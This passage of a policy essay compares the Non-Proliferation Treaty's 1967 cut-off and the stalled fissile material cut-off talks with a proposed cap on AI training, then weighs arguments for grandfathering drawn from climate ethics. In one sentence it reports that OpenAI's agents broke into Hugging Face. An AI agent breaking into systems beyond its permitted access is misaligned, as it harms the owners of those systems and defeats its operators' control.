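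Vikram Sarabhai, who headed India's atomic energy commission, objected on different grounds. In April 1968 he told an American official that he would find the treaty acceptable if the nuclear powers froze their own nuclear forces and gave stronger guarantees against nuclear threats. He also wanted the treaty to let either every country or no country make peaceful nuclear explosives. Sarabhai opposed an Indian nuclear explosive programme, so his conditions may have been more moderate than his government's. This evidence also comes from Western diplomats' accounts of conversations, not from Indian documents.

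None of these complaints singled out 1 January 1967, and India had little reason to do so, because moving the cut-off by a year or two would have left it in the same position. India objected to any rule that gave China a permanent right to the bomb and denied it to India. When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, India was among the 21 countries that abstained, according to *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), an article in an American law journal.

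Gandhi's and Sarabhai's objections lead to different answers for AI. The freeze Sarabhai wanted would have stopped the nuclear powers from adding to their forces, much as a cap that binds the leaders would stop AI companies from training larger models. But the freeze would have left China's existing weapons in place, and those were what worried Gandhi. A government that mainly resents the leaders' freedom to keep building could accept such a cap, but one that fears the models its neighbour already has would still want its own.

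### A closed class with growing arsenals

Article IX fixed which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states, but the treaty did not limit how many weapons they could have. The five could build more warheads, improve their designs and make new plutonium without breaking the treaty. They promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no numbers or deadline. Timerbaev gives a Cold War peak of 60,000 to 80,000 American and Soviet warheads, and the Soviet Union built most of its share after 1967.

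Shaker observes that the treaty does not account for how far each country's nuclear weapons program had advanced. In 1967 China had only recently begun testing while the United States had thousands of warheads, yet Article IX put them in the same class. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, had raised this problem in 1966 by distinguishing the superpowers, the lesser nuclear powers, the countries that could build a bomb, and the countries that plainly could not. She wondered whether one treaty could cover such different situations.

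The treaty therefore allowed China to narrow the gap with the United States, while India could not legally build nuclear weapons as a member. In the terms used for AI, the nuclear powers kept both their stock (existing weapons) and their flow (new production), while every other member had to promise a flow of zero.

### How well the parallel fits

An AI cap that binds the leaders, like MIRI's, would be much stricter on them, imposing both a ceiling on training and continuous inspection. The nuclear treaty requires nothing like this of the five recognized nuclear states. The United States and Britain volunteered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection, as the 1969 article recounts, but excluded anything with direct military significance. The Soviet Union made no such offer.

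The cap would also be milder on newcomers than the treaty was, since they could train models up to the same ceiling as the leaders. An equivalent nuclear treaty would have let every country build bombs up to a certain size, while the five nuclear-weapon states kept their existing larger bombs but made no more of them. Non-proliferation officials would have regarded that as a disaster, but the arrangement is more reasonable for AI because many models below the ceiling are useful and do not threaten anyone.

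Like the treaty's cut-off date, a cap on AI training would favor states that had acted in time, because a leader would keep the models it had already trained. This would not depend on whether the leader was more careful or needed the models more, and the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state does not depend on such questions either. In both cases, a country can lose out permanently because it had not acted by a particular date.

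The right can also pass to a successor that did not earn it. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear status, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory, joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. In 1968 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told senators that a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. An AI company could similarly acquire old models by buying the company that trained them, unless a treaty ruled this out.

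The politics of an AI cap may also resemble those of the treaty. Before the UN debate, American officials planned to isolate "near-nuclear" states such as India from the large majority with no prospect of building a bomb. Most governments were giving up a weapon they could not have had for decades. Resentment was greatest among countries that were closer to having one, including allies. American intelligence reported Italian unhappiness at a "second-class status". The AI developers that have complained most specifically about a freeze, such as Cohere and the institute in Abu Dhabi, are also slightly behind the leading developers.

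The treaty gave the same status to every country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so China got it with a few tests and the United States with hundreds. The comparison with AI breaks down here because AI ability has no such threshold. A company with a model slightly above the ceiling may have little advantage over one with a model slightly below it, while the owner of a model trained with 500 times more computation may have a very large advantage.

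The list of holders also changes much faster in AI. Any cut-off date within a period of almost ten years would have given the same five nuclear states, while delaying an AI cut-off by a few months could add a company or a country.

The parallel is weaker still because model weights can be copied almost for free. Article I bars the nuclear powers from giving a bomb to anyone, and making a second bomb takes as much plutonium or enriched uranium as the first. By contrast, a university in Kenya that has never trained a large model could download one above MIRI's ceiling and keep running it legally. The closed class under an AI cap would therefore consist of the owners of strong models that nobody else can download. Better training methods might also let newcomers match an old model. Under the nuclear treaty, technical progress never changes a country's class, so a newcomer that builds a better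 bomb than China's first one is still in breach.

### Choosing a date that has already passed

The cut-off date was already nearly eight months past when the draft containing it appeared in August 1967. It was eighteen months past when the treaty opened for signature and more than three years past when the treaty took effect. No government could qualify by hurrying, so backdating solved the problem that the British delegate had raised, at least for countries that had not yet tested.

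A later cut-off date might have tempted some governments to test a nuclear weapon before it. In April 1968, Australian atomic energy officials told American visitors that they could make a nuclear weapon at very short notice, and the prime minister, John Gorton, was reluctant to give up the option for 25 years. If the cut-off had been the day the treaty took effect, Australia would have had almost two years from that conversation to carry out a test. It is impossible to know whether it would have tried. The officials may have exaggerated, and a test would have damaged Australia's alliance with the United States.

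Governments have taken advantage of the delay before a limit took effect in another nuclear agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, but its 150-kiloton ceiling was to apply only from 31 March 1976. In the months between, both held tests far above it. They would probably have held some of those tests anyway, so the record does not show how many they brought forward.

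MIRI's draft has no backdated cut-off, so the protected stock would keep growing until the agreement took effect, even if nobody rushed to add to it. The nuclear treaty entered into force about two and a half years after the draft of August 1967. If the largest AI training runs grew fivefold each year, they would become almost sixty times larger in that time, although rules on training during the talks could prevent some of the growth.

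The words "entered into force" could also bring back the British delegate's problem. Under Article IX(4), the nuclear treaty enters into force for a late joiner on the day that country deposits its papers. If an AI treaty used the phrase in that sense, a country could stay outside, train strong models, and then join. The nuclear drafters avoided this by giving a calendar date, and an AI treaty could do the same in one line.

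A past cut-off date would take much more from the leading states in AI than it took from the nuclear powers, which had all tested before the 1967 date and so lost nothing. At fivefold yearly growth in training computation, a cut-off eighteen months before signature would exclude models trained with up to eleven times as much computation as the largest protected ones. Some of those models would already be in commercial use, and their owners would have to withdraw them. A backdated cut-off would therefore be a partial drawdown, and the leaders would resist it for that reason.

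Negotiators could instead set the cut-off at the day they announced the talks, much as the date in the nuclear treaty followed the UN appeal. Companies would then know that they might have to retire any larger model they finished during the negotiations. Some might slow down, but others might spend the money anyway and lobby against the treaty to protect their investment. If the announcement leaked early, the rush would start sooner.

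A fixed date would also be harder to enforce for models than for bombs. Other countries can detect and date a large nuclear explosion, so only a secret test could have exploited the gap that Shaker describes. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company finished training a model. A developer could break the cap after the cut-off and claim that the new model was an old one, and MIRI's draft has no register of existing models for inspectors to check. One remedy would be for every owner to give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each protected model, a short code computed from its weights, on the day of the cut-off. Inspectors could later check any model they found against these fingerprints without having held a copy of the weights.

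## Why has a ban on new bomb material stalled over old stocks?

The 1967 date fixed which countries could keep nuclear weapons, but those countries could go on making material for them. Since 1993 governments have been trying to negotiate a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would forbid every country, including the United States and Russia, to make new material for bombs. In its usual form, the treaty would not cover existing stocks. It is the nearest real counterpart to an AI training cap that binds the leaders. Negotiators have spent three weeks on it in more than thirty years, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009, mainly because of the old stocks.

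### The material and the mandate

Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction, and bomb makers use two kinds. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium (HEU) by raising the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and chemical plants separate it from the used fuel. Both are hard to make and last for thousands of years, so material made in 1960 can still be used in a bomb today.

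In December 1993 the UN General Assembly recommended negotiating a "non-discriminatory" and verifiable treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and works by consensus, so any member can keep the talks from starting.

Governments disagreed about existing stocks from the beginning. According to *Negotiation of a Ban on the Production of Fissile Material* (2013), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the five recognised nuclear states and India wanted to exclude these stocks from the ban. Pakistan and many others wanted governments to declare their stocks. Egypt and some of its neighbours, with Israel in mind, wanted stocks placed under international supervision.

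The Conference asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find a basis for talks. His report of March 1995, known as the Shannon mandate, proposed negotiating a ban on "production" but did not settle whether the treaty would cover past production. Shannon recorded only the delegations' agreement that any of them could raise other issues once the talks began. Each side could therefore interpret the mandate in its own way and accept it. Zamir Akram, who later represented Pakistan in Geneva, called the mandate "an eyewash".

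The talks did not begin, because many countries without nuclear weapons wanted a timetable for disarmament first and the five nuclear states refused. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, Pakistan agreed under American pressure to negotiate on Shannon's terms. The Conference set up a committee that August. It met for the last three weeks of the session, but the Conference could not then agree to renew it.

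According to Mian and Nayyar's 2010 article *Playing the Nuclear Game*, the Bush administration then insisted on a treaty without verification and refused to discuss other subjects, such as nuclear disarmament, so other governments tied the cut-off to those subjects. In May 2009 the Conference finally adopted a programme of work, with Pakistan's consent. Pakistan then disputed the timetable and the choice of chairmen, and by early 2010 it was opposing the talks themselves. So Pakistan's objection to old stocks was one of several reasons the Conference failed before 2009.

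### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan's position has changed little since 1998, when its ambassador, Munir Akram, said it could not "agree to freeze inequality". In 2014, Zamir Akram said a cut-off would "freeze the discriminatory status quo and confront Pakistan's security with a permanent disadvantage", as reported by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. A Pakistani diplomat used nearly the same words at the UN in 2017, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2017), and added that Pakistan was ready to consider a treaty that covered existing stocks.

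Pakistan saw its disadvantage against India as more serious after 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, but not Pakistan, from its trade rules. India could now import uranium for its power stations and keep more of its own for weapons. In *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*, a 2011 interview in Arms Control Today, Akram called the exemption a "game changer" and said that the ambiguity of the Shannon mandate, which Pakistan had accepted in the 1990s, was no longer good enough.

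The interviewer asked Akram whether it was in Pakistan's interest to stop production in both countries while the gap was still small, if India could produce more in future. Akram answered that Pakistan first needed enough material for a credible second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He could not say how much was enough, because that depended on what India did. He also feared that India would divert civilian material to weapons after a treaty.

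Pakistan would prefer a treaty that also covers existing stocks. In 2006 its ambassador proposed that countries move their stocks to civilian use under inspection, starting with those that held the most, until the stocks left uninspected were equal "at the lowest level possible". Pakistan's narrower 2014 proposal would have countries place all their material under inspection except what was already in deployed warheads or stored warhead components. The inspected material would include naval fuel, plutonium from uninspected power reactors and reserves for new warheads.

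So Pakistan, too, would let countries keep some of the material they had already made. IPFM pointed out that India and Pakistan had about the same number of warheads in 2014, so a rule that exempted warheads but covered India's power-reactor plutonium would give Pakistan the parity it wanted. IPFM also suspected that Pakistan might plan to keep all its material in warheads or components, in which case inspectors would see very little of it.

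### Who has how much

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU was in weapons or available for them. Only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium was in weapons or available for them, because the rest either came from civilian programmes or was material that governments had promised not to use for weapons.

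The country figures below are 2023 estimates from Podvig (2024), *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*. The last column converts them to simple warheads at Mian and Nayyar's rates of 25 kilograms of HEU or 5 kilograms of plutonium per warhead. The conversion is only a rough guide, since advanced designs need less.

| Country | HEU available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium available for weapons (tonnes) | Enough for roughly this many simple warheads |
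|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 44,000 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 22,000 |
| France | 25 | 6 | 2,200 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | 1,500 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | 1,100 |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 190 |
| India | none | 0.7 | 140 |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 | 35 |

On these figures Pakistan has about twice as much weapon material as India. India also has about 5 tonnes of HEU, but experts believe it is for submarine reactors.

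The table leaves out India's other plutonium, about 10 tonnes separated from the used fuel of power stations. This reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in a bomb, but Mian and Nayyar assume that 10 kilograms might be enough for one weapon, so the whole stock might make about a thousand. India is far ahead of Pakistan if this material counts and behind if it doesn't.

IPFM leaves this plutonium out of India's weapon total because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor, a type that makes more plutonium while it runs. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to put it directly into weapons, though it could in theory. But India has not promised to keep it out of weapons, and inspectors have access to only 0.4 tonnes of it. Mian and Nayyar cite reports that India used plutonium below weapons grade in at least one of its 1998 tests.

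The breeder itself worries Pakistan more, with some reason. The plutonium that forms in the uranium blanket around its core is weapons-grade, and Mian and Nayyar estimate that it would amount to 90 to 140 kilograms a year if the reactor runs well. Pakistan's four plutonium reactors together produce up to 40 kilograms a year, according to Podvig. But breeders elsewhere have often broken down, and India expected to finish this one in 2011 but only began loading fuel in 2024.

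A cut-off would help Pakistan here, because the breeder's output would be new production and so subject to inspection. Only the plutonium India had already separated would be exempt. Podvig suggests a separate arrangement that would let India burn that plutonium as reactor fuel while assuring others that none of it went into weapons.

The gap between India and Pakistan is also small compared with the others. A cut-off would leave the United States with enough weapon material for about twenty times as many simple warheads as China, and Russia with enough for forty times as many. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and expect its arsenal to keep growing. China's existing material would probably be enough for several hundred more, so a production ban would not stop its present expansion, but it would limit China to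 an arsenal well below those of the United States and Russia.

### What the critics reply

In Dawn's *Pakistan and the FMCT* (2012), a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that nobody with authority in Pakistan would let foreign inspectors verify the location and size of its stocks. He reasoned that a treaty covering stocks would therefore threaten Pakistan's deterrent more than the treaty it was blocking, which would leave them untouched. Pakistan's 2014 proposal partly meets this objection by exempting warheads and components, but the treaty would then cover less.

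He also argued that Pakistan had the steps in the wrong order. Before governments could reduce stocks, inspectors would have to verify that nobody was adding to them, so even the treaty Pakistan says it wants would have to begin with the halt in production it refuses. This is persuasive on verification, but the halt and the reduction are separate promises. Pakistan would have to keep the first at once and then rely on India, and on countries with much larger stocks, to keep the second.

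Other critics point to what Pakistan gains by waiting. It was building new reactors at Khushab when it began to block the talks, and Mian and Nayyar note that a halt would have wasted the investment, since the reactors make no electricity. In 2009, by their estimate, it had material for about 100 simple weapons. The 2023 figures give 300. India's weapon plutonium hardly changed in that time: experts put it at 0.7 tonnes in 2009, 0.57 in 2014 and 0.7 again in 2023, which also shows how rough these numbers are. (Some of Pakistan's apparent growth may likewise come from better estimates.)

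Pakistan has also raised its view of how much material is enough. In October 1998 its foreign minister said government scientists saw no harm in signing a cut-off treaty because the country already had the material it needed to maintain the regional balance. UNIDIR suggested in 2013 that Pakistan would probably hold out until its new plants had produced what it wanted. More than ten years later, with several times the material it had in 1998 and about as many warheads as India, it was still refusing. Pakistan can answer that the Indian exemption changed its needs and that it has asked all along for the treaty to cover stocks.

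Pakistan itself weakened the argument that old stocks were the obstacle. In the 2011 interview, Akram said that Pakistan would enter negotiations, even on the ambiguous mandate, if it received the same trade exemption as India. That exemption would have done nothing about old stocks. The Dawn article concluded that "if status trumps security", the security arguments could not be very serious. This goes a little too far, because being treated as India's equal was a real aim, and Akram said that the principle mattered more to him than the nuclear fuel. But his offer does suggest that a concession on something other than stocks might once have started the talks.

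Pakistan is not the only reluctant government. According to Mian and Nayyar, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign, and some states may be keeping quiet while Pakistan objects. Egypt's complaint is closer to Pakistan's. At the UN in 2025, its delegate called for "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty", according to a UN transcript.

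### Ways of dealing with old material

Podvig, who works at UNIDIR, describes how a cut-off treaty could handle existing stocks without requiring governments to give them all up.

The easiest stocks to deal with are excess material, meaning whatever a government decides it no longer needs. Most reductions since the Cold War have come from such material. Under an agreement with the United States, Russia turned about 500 tonnes of weapon uranium into fuel for power stations, enough for 20,000 simple bombs at 25 kilograms each. The United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 8 tonnes of plutonium, and Britain moved about 5 tonnes of plutonium from its military programme to civilian inspection. Governments did all this without a cut-off treaty requiring it, but each chose its own amount, and Russia still has more weapon uranium than all other countries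 together.

Disarmament material is material from weapons that governments agree to scrap under another treaty. Podvig proposes that the cut-off treaty supply the inspectors and procedures for destroying this material. The United States and Russia could then have sent their surplus plutonium through this system without having to negotiate a special agreement.

The third option is for every member to declare how much material it has, which would give later reductions a starting point. Warheads are secret, so inspectors couldn't check the whole figure at first, but Podvig describes a method called deferred verification, in which a state declares its sensitive stock separately. He thinks it would be harder to decide how much each country must then give up, because negotiators would need to agree on how many warheads a country may have, how much material goes into each and how large a reserve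 it needs. He finds it "difficult to imagine" governments accepting a rule that set how much of their own material was excess.

Voluntary reductions in plutonium stocks have proved fragile. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each. Russia suspended its part in 2016, largely because the United States had changed its disposal method without Russia's consent, and withdrew in October 2025. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the agreement was never legally in force because the Russian government never officially published the ratification law that the president signed in 2011. A 2016 decree in which Russia promised not to use the material for weapons seems to remain in effect, though its legal status is unclear.

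Material that a country sets aside but doesn't destroy can go back into weapons decades later. The United States stopped its disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the surplus plutonium to industry. France has gone further and says it will use material from warheads it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.

Podvig also reports that those who want the treaty to cover stocks worry that countries that never made bomb material would have no leverage over disarmament if the treaty did not oblige the others to reduce their stocks. Some of them cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they gave up the bomb for good in return for a vague promise to negotiate. As a compromise, Podvig proposes a treaty that bans only new production but includes a firm commitment to eliminate all weapon material, with an inspection system ready for that task. He concedes that the commitment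 would be hard to enforce, so it would answer the concern only in part.

### Where things stand in 2026

France, Britain, Russia and the United States long ago announced that they had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. China is thought to have stopped too but has never formally said so, and it no longer reports its civilian plutonium. India and Pakistan still produce weapons material, Israel probably does too, and North Korea is able to.

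Many countries that would give up nothing under a ban still support one. In the United Nations' *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, a working paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, eighteen countries and the European Union called for progress. Britain, the only nuclear-armed state among them, can no longer make weapons-grade plutonium, according to Podvig. Pakistan's delegate objected to this kind of supporter in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024), complaining of "cost-free proposals" from states that had already amassed tonnes of the material.

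The review conference failed in May 2026, the third in a row to do so, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimated that India had about 190 warheads by early 2026, Deccan Chronicle reported. Pakistan had about 170, according to The Tribune.

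The Conference on Disarmament has recognised a "longstanding impasse on the commencement of negotiations on any agenda item". In August 2026 Pakistan took over its rotating presidency for the rest of the year's session. The cut-off treaty was still on the list of subjects, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency*.

### What carries over to AI

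A cap on AI training would probably face a holdout like Pakistan, most likely a country or company that is slightly behind and in the middle of an expensive expansion. It would see an equal ban on new production as unequal, because the leaders would keep what they already have. A promise to deal with old models later would probably not be enough, since Pakistan stopped accepting a similar promise about old stocks once its rival's position improved.

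The Shannon mandate also suggests that an AI agreement shouldn't be vague about existing models. Every government accepted the mandate because it was ambiguous about existing stocks, but the dispute then moved from the text of the treaty to the terms for starting talks. MIRI's draft at least makes explicit that owners would keep their models. If a summit announced a freeze without mentioning existing models, each government could assume whatever suited it.

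Negotiators of a cap on AI training would face an argument like the one over India's plutonium, about what to count. Experts can reasonably leave out reactor-grade plutonium because it is poor bomb material. But chips that serve customers can also train models, so states that are behind would trust a count only if it included nearly every large cluster.

A cap on AI training would demand a larger sacrifice from the leaders, though. The big nuclear powers stopped making bomb material when they had far more than they needed, so a cut-off would require them to give up almost nothing. The leading AI companies are still training larger models and would have to give up runs they have planned and partly paid for. It would be unfair to call a cap proposed to them today "cost-free", but it would be fair if they waited until their existing models could keep improving without larger training runs.

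Leading states could also start an AI cap without the consent of the states behind them. Akram said in an interview that the five nuclear powers were free to turn their halt in production into a treaty among themselves. They have not done so, and such a treaty would change little because the countries known to be producing bomb material would be outside it. An AI cap agreed by the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's largest training runs from the first day. Other countries could not block it in Geneva, so they would lack the leverage that Pakistan gets from its veto there.

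Nuclear stocks are harder to catch up with than AI models. Better warhead designs get more weapons out of the same material, but no improvement in method will give Pakistan the equivalent of Russia's 672 tonnes. An AI cap could fairly be called a "permanent disadvantage" only if it also restricted the research that newcomers need to catch up, as MIRI's draft does.

Disposal is also easier to check for uranium than for models. Once Russia had blended its uranium down to reactor fuel, it could get weapon material back only by enriching it again, but a company that deletes a model may still have another copy.

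Pakistan's delay worked partly because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had stopped making bomb material and India was adding weapon plutonium slowly. Each year without a treaty therefore brought Pakistan closer to the stockpile it wanted. A state trailing in AI that blocked a cap would face leaders that are still scaling up, so each year of delay would leave it further behind unless it could grow faster than they did.

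## Is it fair to let holders keep what they had first?

In complaining about frozen inequality, Pakistan assumes that the countries with the most bomb material have no special right to keep it. Philosophers and economists have debated this kind of right mainly over pollution, because governments have often let existing polluters carry on, a practice called grandfathering. A government may give companies free permits in proportion to their past emissions, or it may set a pollution standard for new power stations and exempt the old ones. Most of the arguments about fairness concern permits, although a cap on AI training works more like the exemption for old power stations.

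### Reliance and consent

Holders can say that they made their plans under the old rules. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, an economics paper on stricter rules for newer facilities, reports that many policymakers think it unfair to change the rules midway. It says that stricter rules for newer facilities are also popular because pollution controls are often cheaper to fit to a new plant than to add to an old one, at least in the short run, and because politicians feel more pressure from existing plants than from unbuilt ones.

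Leading AI companies relied on the old rules when they bought chips and trained models, and their customers built products on those models. But the companies that trail them relied on the same rules. Suppose one company finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP in March, and a competitor has bought the chips and hired the staff for an equal run in September. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that takes effect in June would block the competitor's run but leave the first company's model alone. If reliance is a reason to let the first company keep its model, it is also a reason to help the competitor.

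Reliance would also justify only a temporary exemption. A power station may need decades to earn back its cost, but a leading AI model has usually had a year or two to earn money before better models replaced it. A treaty could respect the owner's expectations by letting the owner sell the model for about that long.

Leading states may also refuse to sign unless they can keep what they have. Richard Revesz, who directs a policy institute at New York University's law school, said at a 2016 event that exempting existing polluters from American clean-air rules was partly "a way to buy the support of existing sources" (Harvey 2016). Many philosophers accept such bargains without thinking them fair. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, compares this to accepting concessions to the Mafia because they are better than a bloodbath.

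For AI, this argument is strong, because a cap that the United States or China rejected would do little. But it doesn't determine how large the concession must be. The leaders already gain something from a cap, since it stops their rivals too. And when the United States and China agree to let each other keep their models, much of the burden falls on countries that have no vote.

### First use

Bovens thinks that early users have a moral claim and not just bargaining power. He starts from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people could come to own unclaimed land by working it, provided they left enough equally good land for others and took no more than they could use. Some people then fence large plots, some fence small ones and some prefer to work for wages. The community stops further fencing when it would start to harm others. Bovens sees nothing unfair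 in the unequal result.

He then treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases as the common land. The first steam engines used a little of it and harmed nobody. Once the capacity ran short, nobody should have increased their use, but those who were already using it kept a claim to a share.

Nobody can fence off part of the sky, so Bovens would express the claims as quotas, like limits on each boat's catch from a lake. He also accepts that governments noticed the problem too late, in which case only the use that came before the harm began supports a claim, and countries owe something for what they added afterwards. Another objection is that emissions harm people such as the inhabitants of Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, rather than getting in the way of other emitters. Bovens replies that farms can also harm outsiders, for instance by using up open land that city dwellers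 need for recreation, and that we might then forbid new farms but would not break up the old ones.

One company's AI training run uses up nothing its rivals need except chips and electricity, which they could buy too. The reason for a cap is the danger to everyone. If the world can tolerate only a few very capable models, the leaders might argue that they built theirs before that limit was reached.

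Holders' claim to their models would be better than a polluter's in one respect, because they set out to build the models, while emissions are a by-product. But they trained the models on text that millions of other people wrote, so the labour in them is only partly theirs. Their claim to user data is weaker still, because customers typed most of it. Engineers' skill is the easiest of the four stocks to defend, since knowing a method takes nothing from anyone else. A ban on teaching the method, as in MIRI's draft, would make it harder to defend, because others could no longer acquire equally good knowledge.

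Bovens's argument would also protect fewer models than the draft does, because it covers only what people took before the harm began. If some models in service when a treaty takes effect are already dangerous, their owners could not use his argument to claim them, even if they were legal to build.

Bovens thinks that even legitimate early use has limits. If Americans emitted a hundred times as much per person as Indians before emissions did any harm, he says, it would be close to "moral madness" to fix that ratio for the future. He explains why with an example from Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended strong property rights. Several people own wells in a dry region, and all the wells but one run dry. Nozick thinks that the owner of the last working well may not charge whatever he likes if he was merely lucky, though perhaps he may if he looked after his well and the others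 neglected theirs. Bovens adds that this excuse weakens with each generation, and doubts that an heir who spends his days surfing in Malibu could use it.

Under a low cap, the owner of the best old model would be like the owner of the last working well, except that others would lack a comparable model because the treaty forbids building one, not because of neglect or bad luck. Even if good work explains the leader's strong model, it does not explain why nobody else may build one.

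Bovens also imagines two closures in 1960. In one, a town gives licences to everyone who already keeps a boat on its lake, and newcomers must buy a licence from an existing owner. He finds this reasonable. In the other, the world freezes each country's emissions at that year's level, which would have prevented emerging economies from industrialising. He thinks nobody would have accepted this. The rule is the same, but someone who can't get a boat can find another hobby, while a country that can't industrialise stays poor.

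The leading states' claim to keep their advantage becomes weaker as AI becomes more important. A country without strong models loses little if they are only a convenience, but if they will decide which countries are rich and secure, it is in the position of a country that could not industrialise. A government that argues strong AI is too decisive to let a rival catch up cannot easily also argue that the rival loses little by being forbidden to try.

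Bovens defends emission rights that are "steadily converging but initially unashamedly unequal". Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) also defend grandfathering, but in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* they argue that his Lockean justification fails and offer one based on luck instead. On Bovens's version, a leading state could keep its models at first, but its advantage would have to shrink on some schedule. MIRI's draft has no such schedule, and its restrictions on research block the main way the advantage would shrink without one.

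### The cost of giving something up

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues that people who emit a lot find it harder to cut their emissions to a given low level, because their jobs, homes and habits depend on emissions. He thinks this gives them some claim to a larger share. The claim does not rely on who came first, and stronger claims can outweigh it.

In Knight's example, two equally rich people emit 10 tonnes and 5 tonnes, and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would cut the larger emitter by 5 tonnes and the smaller by nothing. Knight would give them about 6 and 4 tonnes, cuts of 4 tonnes and 1. He applies the same reasoning to Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes in 2009 but emitted about 18 and 9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. A limit of 6 tonnes for each would cut Australia's emissions by two-thirds and Germany's by one-third,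 while limits of 8 and 4 tonnes would cut both by a little over half.

Knight thinks that poor countries' needs outweigh this claim almost entirely, so the claim mainly helps to divide the burden among rich countries. In AI, it might affect how the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates share a reduction, but it would give the United States little support against Kenya.

Even among rich countries, Knight's argument falls well short of what a cap on new training would give the leaders. His large emitter keeps the larger share but makes the larger cut, from 10 tonnes to 6. A leader whose existing models are exempt cuts nothing from that stock. (It does give up future runs, but so does everyone else with plans for one.)

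Losing a model would also largely hurt its users. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one would struggle if the owner had to withdraw it. But most of this dependence is recent. Motorists who live far from any railway have relied on cars for decades. A firm that lost a model released last spring could go back to the one it used the previous winter. The disruption would grow with each year that governments waited. That disruption is a good reason to keep services running for a while, but a much weaker reason to let the owner keep the profits.

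### Who made the problem?

Knight quotes Simon Caney, a political philosopher and perhaps the best-known critic of grandfathered emissions, who writes that the idea "seems perverse" and has "very little, if anything, to recommend it" as a matter of justice. The objection is that grandfathering gives the largest share to those who did the most damage and the smallest to those who did almost none.

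This objection is weaker for existing AI models than for past carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide that factories released a century ago is still warming the planet, but a model trained in 2023 does not add to the danger every year just by existing. Supporters of a cap mostly fear harm from systems that nobody has built yet, so deleting every copy of GPT-4 would do little to prevent it.

But the leaders' money and methods have brought the dangerous systems closer, and if Amodei is right, their current models help to build the next ones. Some models in use have also already done harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

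Early industrialists could say that they did not know they were changing the climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* discusses two replies to this excuse. One is that it has not been plausible in recent decades, and the other is that people who gained from the emissions may owe something even if they were ignorant. AI developers could hardly use the excuse, since several of the leading companies were founded by people who said at the time that they feared the technology.

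Knight discusses a related argument by Axel Gosseries, another philosopher who writes on climate justice. Gosseries holds that people who lose when a rule changes deserve no compensation if the old rule was obviously illegitimate. For example, men who lose the privileges that workplace discrimination gave them can't ask women to compensate them. Knight answers that men who lose more might still ask for help from men who lose less. He adds that ordinary people in high-emitting countries did not choose their country's policy and can't see the harm they cause as plainly as a slave owner could.

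Training large models was not obviously illegitimate, so on Gosseries's test the developers might deserve something. But Knight's excuse for ordinary people fits AI executives badly, because they made the decisions themselves and know more about the risks than almost anyone. It fits their customers and most of their staff much better.

A different objection, from the encyclopedia entry, is that emissions have no value in themselves. People want warm houses and transport, and emissions are a side effect of getting them. If two people live equally well, one on fossil fuel and the other on solar power, the second has no complaint about emitting less. A country short of permits can build solar panels, or buy more permits if the rules allow it. Caney notes in *Just Emissions* that when permits can be traded, distributing them fairly is not the same as distributing actual emissions.

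A country that wants strong AI may not have either option. Under MIRI's draft, nobody can buy the right to train above 10^24 FLOP. Whether this is unfair depends on what the country wants AI for. A clinic in Kenya that needs help reading X-rays is no worse off than the person with solar power if it can buy answers cheaply from the owner of an old model. But the Indian government may want to be sure that no foreign company can cut it off, or that its army is not facing a rival with better AI. Buying answers would not be enough for those purposes, because it would need to control a model as strong as its rival's.

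### Free permits and windfalls

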